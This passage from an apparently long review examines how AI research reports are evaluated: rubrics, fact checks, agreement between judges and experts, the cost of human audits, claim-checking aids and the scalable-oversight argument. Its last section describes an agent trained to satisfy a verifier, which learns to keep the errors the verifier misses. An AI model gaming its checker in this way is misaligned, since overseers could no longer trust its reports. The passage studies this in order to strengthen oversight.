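| CLAIMPROBE (Wu) | Claim | Both | – | Response to a new report writer in three systems | Agents omit evidence and misattribute claims while rubric scores stay stable |
| DEER (Han and colleagues) | Claim and rubric item | Precision for claims, recall through experts' notes | Experts wrote the requests, rubric and notes | Correlation of 0.75 on 45 reports | Form is better than analysis, and search improves evidence but not analysis |
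| LiveResearchBench (Wang and colleagues) | Checklist item, error or citation | Both | More than 1,500 hours | Under 60% for single ratings, high for the methods adopted | Agents collect information better than they analyse it |
| DREAM (Avraham and colleagues) | Criteria that an agent devises | Both | No reference reports | Controlled comparison with earlier benchmarks | Judges with tools notice more false and outdated facts |
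| RAVine (Xu and colleagues) | Nugget and block of text | Recall of facts, both for citations | TREC's questions and relevance labels | Comparison of several models | Good searching does not guarantee a good report |

### Fact lists and rubrics

A fact list can check whether the report on Neravil, the invented stroke drug, mentions that the trial excluded people over 75, but it can't easily test whether the recommendation takes this into account. A rubric can, with a criterion such as "bases its advice on evidence about people like the patient". *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a model to audit rubrics. The model's instructions call for criteria that test comparison, synthesis and causal explanation, and warn against a checklist of isolated facts. A rubric can also test whether a report repeats itself and whether its argument is coherent. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues built a separate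 benchmark for logical quality because they found that most evaluations overlook it.

*DeepTRACE* found that research agents gave highly one-sided answers to debatable questions. A claim check would miss this fault if each statement were true, but a rubric that requires the opposing case could catch it. The audit also found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, which a rubric about balance would not reveal.

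Experts take a long time to write criteria. *ResearchRubrics* has more than 2,500, covering factual grounding, reasoning and clarity, and they took over 2,800 hours of work, or roughly an hour each. Extracting criteria from reports that experts have already written is faster. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench II, a benchmark with 9,430 criteria that a program extracted from investigative articles. Experts revised them in more than 400 hours, or about two and a half minutes each. *RubricAtlas* (2026) also starts from expert reports, and tests its criteria by deleting material from a report and checking whether the scores change. The same test would be useful for any method meant to detect omissions.

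The ResearchRubrics criteria have weights, which are negative for flaws. As *Dr.Credit* (2026) explains, a model decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $S$ is the set of criteria that the report meets, including any flaws it has. Suppose a rubric for the Elmford report gives 4 points for explaining the damage to the pier, 4 for comparing repair with replacement and 2 for being clear to a non-engineer, and takes off 4 for advising the council to reopen the bridge before the repairs. A report that does everything except mention the pier scores 6/10. So does one that covers all three points and then gives the dangerous advice. The council would need to see the individual verdicts, because the total hides which failure it has in front of it.

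A rubric also leaves most of a report's claims unchecked. ResearchRubrics has about 25 criteria for each of its 101 requests, while a 5,000-word report may contain 230 to 1,100 claims. A judge that has only the report's text can check whether a figure is present, but not whether it matches the source.

Scores can also depend on how a team applies the criteria. *Dr.Credit* uses yes-or-no verdicts for ResearchRubrics, but the judge's instructions in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) allow three levels. A report that partly meets many criteria could get quite different scores from the two teams, so their published scores aren't directly comparable.

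### How far judges and experts agree

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that covers several fields, notes that the earlier benchmarks it compares itself with all use language models as judges. It also notes that none of them took its tasks directly from a widely available research agent, so high scores on them may not predict how well a system answers the questions people actually ask.

The choice of judge can affect which agent is rated best. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each apply the 931 criteria of ResearcherBench to three agents' reports. The two judges' scores for individual questions correlated at 0.54 to 0.82. Only one judge found a significant difference between the two best agents. The judges agreed more consistently about which questions were hard than about which agent was best.

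Fact-based and rubric-based methods are hard to compare on agreement with people, because researchers measure it differently for each. For facts, they usually check whether a person and a model give the same verdict. At TREC 2024, automatic keys and matching ranked whole systems much as assessors did but were far less reliable for individual answers. For rubrics, researchers often compare the total score with a person's overall impression. *DRBench Pro* (2026), for example, averaged the ratings of three annotators with PhD-level expertise, who each scored 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. A method can match that average well and still miss a false claim that none of the three noticed.

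Experts miss some false claims. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims from research reports, including some whose correct verdicts the researchers already knew. Without help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these known claims correctly. A verifier that agreed perfectly with them would be wrong on the other 39.2%. *DeepFact* therefore allows a benchmark's verdicts to be revised in light of later evidence instead of treating the first expert's answer as final.

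### Newer agents

Audits from 2026 still find many claims that a reader can't confirm. *DeepResearchEval* (January 2026) checked the statements in reports from nine agents. The table gives the averages for five of those agents.

| Agent | Statements | Right | Wrong | Not verifiable | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% |
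| Doubao | 80.8 | 56.1 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 69.5% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |

Every agent made more unverifiable statements than wrong ones. DeepSeek's agent had the highest precision of the five, but Doubao's gave almost three times as many correct statements, along with four times as many wrong ones. These agents have probably changed since then.

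*Deep FinResearch Bench* (April 2026) found that 10% to 20% of the claims in agents' financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. The wrong date could mislead a reader about the case, while the nonexistent page mainly wastes the time of anyone who tries to check it.

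In November, *AgenticFinBench* (2026) separated these two kinds of failure. Its auditor first looks for support in the full record of what the agent did, then checks outside sources if that record is insufficient or contradictory. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the record doesn't support it and outside evidence contradicts it. Between 43% and 91% of the claims that would have counted as hallucinations for lack of support alone turned out to be correct. Even the low end suggests caution with audits that measure hallucination against retrieved evidence, as CLAIMPROBE does, because some of the hallucinations they count may be true statements that the agent made from memory.

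Developers don't always publish a citation check for a new agent. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* includes September results on an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, but only for the part that scores qualities such as insight and readability. It leaves out FACT, the part that checks citations, so readers can't tell from those results whether the agent's sources support its claims. For ResearchRubrics, the developers followed the benchmark's standard procedure and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, as the judge. Keeping the same judge makes scores comparable over time, but an old judge may miss a newer agent's mistakes.

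The most recent results concern agents that carry out research as well as write it up. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported in December that researchers had assessed 135 papers by nine agents and found integrity defects in 114, or 84%. No paper met all the criteria that scientists had set, and only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. These papers differ from reports on published sources, and checking one properly can require the data and code behind it as well as the text.

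## How much human checking a long report needs

A person who receives an AI report has to decide how many hours to spend checking it. If the report has 300 claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 25 hours.

Some claims take much longer than five minutes to check. *DeepFact* took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims from technical reports, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, 300 claims would take 127 hours.

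### Reviewing only the flagged claims

Suppose that 15 of the 300 claims are false. A model verifier catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, and the person reviews only the flags. For a report of $N$ claims, let $\pi$ be the share that are false, $c$ the verifier's catch rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. On average,

$$\text{flags} = N\,[\pi c + (1-\pi) f], \qquad \text{missed errors} = N \pi (1-c).$$

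The verifier flags 13.5 of the false claims and 14.25 of the 285 true ones. That makes about 28 flags, half of them on real errors, and reviewing them all takes 2.3 hours. One or two errors that the verifier missed stay in the report.

The table shows the results for other rates. The last three rows use the approximate rates of real verifiers, worked out from the scores in *DeepFact*.

| Verifier | Catches | False alarms | False claims | Flags | Hours | Errors missed |
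|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 5% | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 5% | 3 | 18 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 5% | 45 | 53 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 80% | 8% | 15 | 35 | 2.9 | 3 |
| VeriScore with GPT-4.1 | 77% | 63% | 15 | 191 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Researcher with GPT-4.1 | 25% | 1% | 15 | 7 | 0.6 | 11 |

When a report is very accurate, most flags are false alarms, so the reviewer may stop taking them seriously. Most flags in a poor report mark real errors, but the checker also misses more errors. Forty-five false claims would be 15% of the report's claims. That is in the middle of the range *Deep FinResearch Bench* gives for claims that agents' citations could not confirm, though not all of those claims were false.

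The plan fails in two ways. VeriScore looks for support in snippets from search results, but a single sentence rarely supports a claim in a research report. VeriScore therefore rejects most true claims, and the reviewer saves only nine of the 25 hours. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the *DeepFact* team used as a verifier, tends to accept any source on the right topic. The reviewer can check its seven flags in half an hour, but could easily mistake the short list for a sign of a good report. *DeepFact*'s test included many planted errors and favoured important, risky claims, so these verifiers might do better on an ordinary report.

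Running the DeepFact-Eval verifier with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for this report. Checking ten related claims together cut the total to about $63 but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

The table's figures hold only if the reviewer never makes a mistake. In *DeepFact*, specialists working alone correctly judged 60.8% of 143 claims with known answers. Since 120 of those claims contained planted errors, the specialists must have caught between 53% and 72% of the errors. A reviewer who caught 60% would find nine of the 15 errors in a full 25-hour check. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after they saw a verifier's verdicts and reasons, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger verifiers. A reviewer who upheld 80% of the real flags in the table's first row would find about 11 errors in 2.3 hours. This comparison is rough, but a careful person reading everything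 alone is evidently not a perfect standard.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose the person instead picks 60 claims at random, spends five hours on them and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of the claims were false, the chance of a clean sample would be about $(1-p)^{60}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

The person can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the claims are false. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. The exact limit for a 300-claim report is slightly lower, at 13 false claims, or 4.3%, because the sample covers a fifth of the report.

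Sampling is a poor way to find errors. If 15 claims are false, a sample of 60 will contain three of them on average, and the other 12 will stay in the report. But the result doesn't depend on how good the verifier is, so a person can use sampling to test the verifier. After the verifier has flagged 28 claims, the person can sample from the other 272. A few dozen checks would probably expose a verifier that misses most errors, but confirming that it misses almost none takes many more. To rule out three or more errors among the 272 with 95% confidence, the person would have to check 172 of them and find no errors, which takes over 14 hours.

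A clean sample also can't show whether the report omits anything, because it contains only claims the report makes. To find omissions, the person needs an answer key, which TREC's assessors took about two and a half hours to write from scratch.

A report with a low error rate can still contain one false claim that would change the council's decision, and a random sample of 60 claims has only a 20% chance of including it.

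The person can improve those odds by first reading the report once and asking, for each claim, whether the recommendation would change if the claim were false. A wrong opening year for the footbridge wouldn't matter, but a wrong repair cost could wreck the budget. If the recommendation depends on 20 claims, the person can check all 20 and a random 40 of the other 280 in the same five hours. They will then review any decisive error among the 20, and if the random 40 contain no errors, the limit on the error rate for the rest rises only from about 5% to about 7%.

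With unequal sampling, the person can't estimate the total by simply counting errors. If claim $i$ had a probability $q_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, the estimated number of false claims is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the person finds three errors among the 20 key claims and one among the 40. Each of the 40 represents seven claims, so the estimate is 3 + 7 = 10 errors. Treating all 60 as one random sample would give an estimate of 20.

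The key claims deserve a human check even if the verifier passes them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three annotators judged each of 1,913 claims from answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. A quarter of the claims directly answered the question. All six models tested were less accurate on those than on supplementary claims, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but it judged 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the supplementary claims.

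Choosing claims for human review by the verifier's own confidence is riskier. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that a system sending people only the doubtful cases leaves its confident errors unchecked.

### Early experiments with splitting

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people judge long summaries more consistently when they do it part by part. It used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, each about 200 words long. Three annotators rated how faithful each summary as a whole was to its source. Three also marked each clause as faithful or not, and the score was the share of clauses marked faithful.

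On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 14.0 for overall ratings to 7.8 for clause-by-clause ratings. Some of this drop is expected because an average of many verdicts varies less than a single overall impression. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so the study shows that clause scores are more consistent, but not that they are more accurate.

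Krishna and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if each annotator had judged only a random half of the clauses. The summaries ranked much as before, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between annotators' scores grew by 30% to 40%. The researchers warn that partial checking may not work well on summaries with very few errors. Reports with very few errors are also the hardest to audit, because the checker is looking for one or two false claims among hundreds.

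Highlighting relevant passages in the source didn't help overall. Annotators who saw a program's highlights were right 92% of the time and took a median of 48 seconds per clause, compared with 93% and 41 seconds for those who saw none. The highlights saved time only on the first five clauses of a summary, before the annotators knew the source. Sorting claims by source instead of checking them in page order may therefore be an easy way to improve an audit, because the person has to learn each source only once.

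Ought, which created the AI research assistant Elicit, used splitting to improve AI systems. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer who breaks a task into steps, runs it on papers with known answers, finds the step that fails and fixes or divides it further. If a program misdescribes the placebo in a trial, for example, the developer can see whether it picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on placebos, from 53% to 70% on whether participants stuck to the treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. Because the developer always had the right answers, the experiment shows that splitting helps people locate a failure they already know about, whereas an overseer first has to discover that there is one.

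George and Stuhlmüller (2023), two researchers at Elicit, came closer to the overseer's task in *Factored Verification*, where they had models check summaries of academic papers claim by claim. This raised ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test from 61.2% to 71.2%, but GPT-4's only from 75.5% to 76.2%. The researchers inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" ones but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They thought they would have missed many of the subtle errors without the model's critiques. But they saw the critiques before deciding, so they may have agreed with some verdicts out of deference.

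### Claim-checking aids

More recent studies have tested what to show people checking an AI's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation by a language model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

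| What people saw | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

The most important result is that people with the explanation were fastest but missed most of the errors, although the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The study was a severe test because the model was prompted to justify each answer, right or wrong, while the participants had read that a different AI would check the answers. A verifier with neutral instructions would probably mislead people less often, but an overseer would still do better to start with the passages than with a model's argument.

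It may also matter whether people judge a claim before or after they see the verifier's verdict. The *DeepFact* specialists judged first. They kept their answer 83% of the time when they were right and the verifier was wrong, and switched 80% of the time when the reverse was true. They were also specialists with a financial reason to be careful, so the order may not fully explain these results.

Showing people the evidence for each claim can make them trust an AI less without making them edit its text more. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an AI's answers into claims, matches each claim to evidence in the source papers and lists claims from the papers that the answer omits. Twenty-six NASA researchers used this interface and an ordinary one with citations to edit AI-written text about missions to Mars. With the claim-by-claim interface,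 their trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they left about as much of its text unchanged. They also found the interface harder to use. The study counted changed words, not corrected errors, so the edits may still have been better.

The most encouraging result comes from a study of peer review, *FactReview* (2026), in which ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers under each of three conditions. Without help, they found 5.6 issues per paper in 95.6 minutes. With a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes. With a report from a program that extracts and checks a paper's claims, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. The students could take issues straight from the program's report, so the study measures how well the students and the program worked together and doesn't show whether the students became better judges.

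Other aids saved time by narrowing down what people had to read. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined records of 96 web tasks and found that only three of the about 12 steps an agent took per task mattered for checking the answer. Their tool shows the pages behind those steps, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. In a test with 14 people, it reduced time and effort on the tasks that people completed correctly. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that students located errors in solutions to school maths problems more easily when they could step through the reasoning interactively.

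An automatic checker can also be least accurate on misleading claims, where people most need help. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked claims in data-driven articles with an automatic tool. The tool gave the right verdict in 44 of 45 cases when the claim was sound, but in only 12 of 29 when it was misleading. The participants were right in 42 of the same 45 cases and 15 of the same 29. Ten participants treated a chart or other visual evidence as a reason to stop checking.

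Confidence labels are an unreliable substitute for evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 5,151 people that labels showing confidence or sources had only small effects on how people perceived an answer. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gave people an AI's verdict on a claim, its certainty and an explanation, and let them open the evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI made more use of the explanations, and those who relied on it less made more use of the evidence. This is a correlation, so the explanations may not have caused the reliance.

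None of these studies isolates the effect of splitting, because the aids they tested also retrieved evidence, gave verdicts or rearranged the page. *EvidenceLens* (2026) proposes a suitable test for financial reports, in which people would see the answer alone, the answer with citations, a list of claims, or the full interface. Its developers have not run the test yet.

### The oversight argument

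The argument that fact-by-fact checking can provide scalable oversight has four premises:

1. A report is good if its parts are good.
2. A checker who is weaker than the writer can judge each part.
3. Errors are independent enough to average out.
4. The list of parts is complete.

If all four are true, a person can vouch for a report that they could not have judged as a whole.

The Neravil report gave inaccurate advice even though its facts were accurate, so good parts don't always make a good report. Models also have trouble combining facts. Reppert and colleagues cite a study in which models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had correctly answered all the smaller questions that each one depended on. An inference can be checked as a part too, if someone notices it and adds it to the list of claims. But judging a claim such as "The trial's results apply to an 84-year-old" takes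 medical knowledge that the daughter doesn't have.

Two studies cast doubt on the premise about weaker checkers. George and Stuhlmüller asked contractors without specialist knowledge to evaluate academic claims, and the contractors agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones. In *DeepFact*, specialists working alone did poorly even in their own fields. The best reply is that judging evidence is easier than finding it. The same specialists reached 90.9% accuracy once verifiers had done the searching, although by then they also knew the reports better. But someone still has to find the right evidence. In 11.2% of the decisions on claims with known answers, both the specialist and the verifier were wrong, and the specialist never corrected the error.

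Independence matters because it determines how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose two verifiers each miss a share $m$ of the errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If $m$ is 0.1 and the two verifiers miss errors independently, adding the second cuts the expected number of missed errors in the 300-claim report from 1.5 to 0.15. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls only to about 0.8. If they always miss the same errors, it stays at 1.5.

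Verifiers may also share the writer's mistakes. A verifier with the same training data or search engine as the writer may trust the same incorrect source. It may also defer to the report itself. When *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* added the original question and full answer to the prompt, one open model went from labelling 54% of claims "supported" to 93%, even though it was told to judge only the claim. The two commercial models tested changed much less. An overseer can reduce the problem by using a different model that runs its own searches, and by giving it the rewritten claims without the surrounding report.

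Random sampling by a person is a stronger reply, because the limit of 13 false claims holds even if all the errors have one cause. But the person must pick claims individually from the whole report. Someone who checked six pages with ten claims each could easily miss a bad source that affects only the other pages. The person must also be able to recognise the errors, so no sample would reveal a mistake that fools everyone.

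It is hardest to test whether the list of claims is complete. Schmidt and colleagues found that the number of claims depends on who splits the text, so a different splitter might not produce 300. A second splitter can recover some claims that the first one missed, but neither can list what the writer left out of the report.

A partial check for missing facts is to have two people write answer keys separately and compare them, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one engineer lists 14 required facts about the Elmford footbridge, another lists 12, and ten are on both lists. Together they have 16 facts. The estimated total is 14 × 12 / 10, or 16.8, which suggests that both missed about one fact. The method works only if the engineers overlook facts independently. They probably both remember the obvious facts and forget the same obscure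 ones, in which case more than one is missing.

An agent with an incentive to look accurate threatens all four premises. Reppert and colleagues warn that training on judgements of finished work can produce results that look good but are worse in ways that are hard to measure. If a developer trained an agent to satisfy the verifier in the audit budget, the agent could learn to avoid the 13 or 14 errors that the verifier catches and keep making the one or two that it misses. It could also learn to make new errors that the verifier misses. The number of flags would fall by half and the report would look much better, but the verifier's catch rate on the remaining errors would be close to zero.

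The remedy that Reppert and colleagues favour is to supervise the steps of the work instead of rewarding only the result. Developers can also keep the overseer's verifier out of training and add human checks that the agent can't predict. If a person checks a random fifth of the claims, an undetected false claim earns the agent a reward $g$, and a detected one costs it $L$, then false claims don't pay as long as

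$$0.2\,L > 0.8\,g,$$

which means that the penalty has to be more than four times the reward. But a penalty can discourage only the errors that the person recognises, and *DeepFact*'s specialists, working alone, missed more than a quarter of the planted ones.
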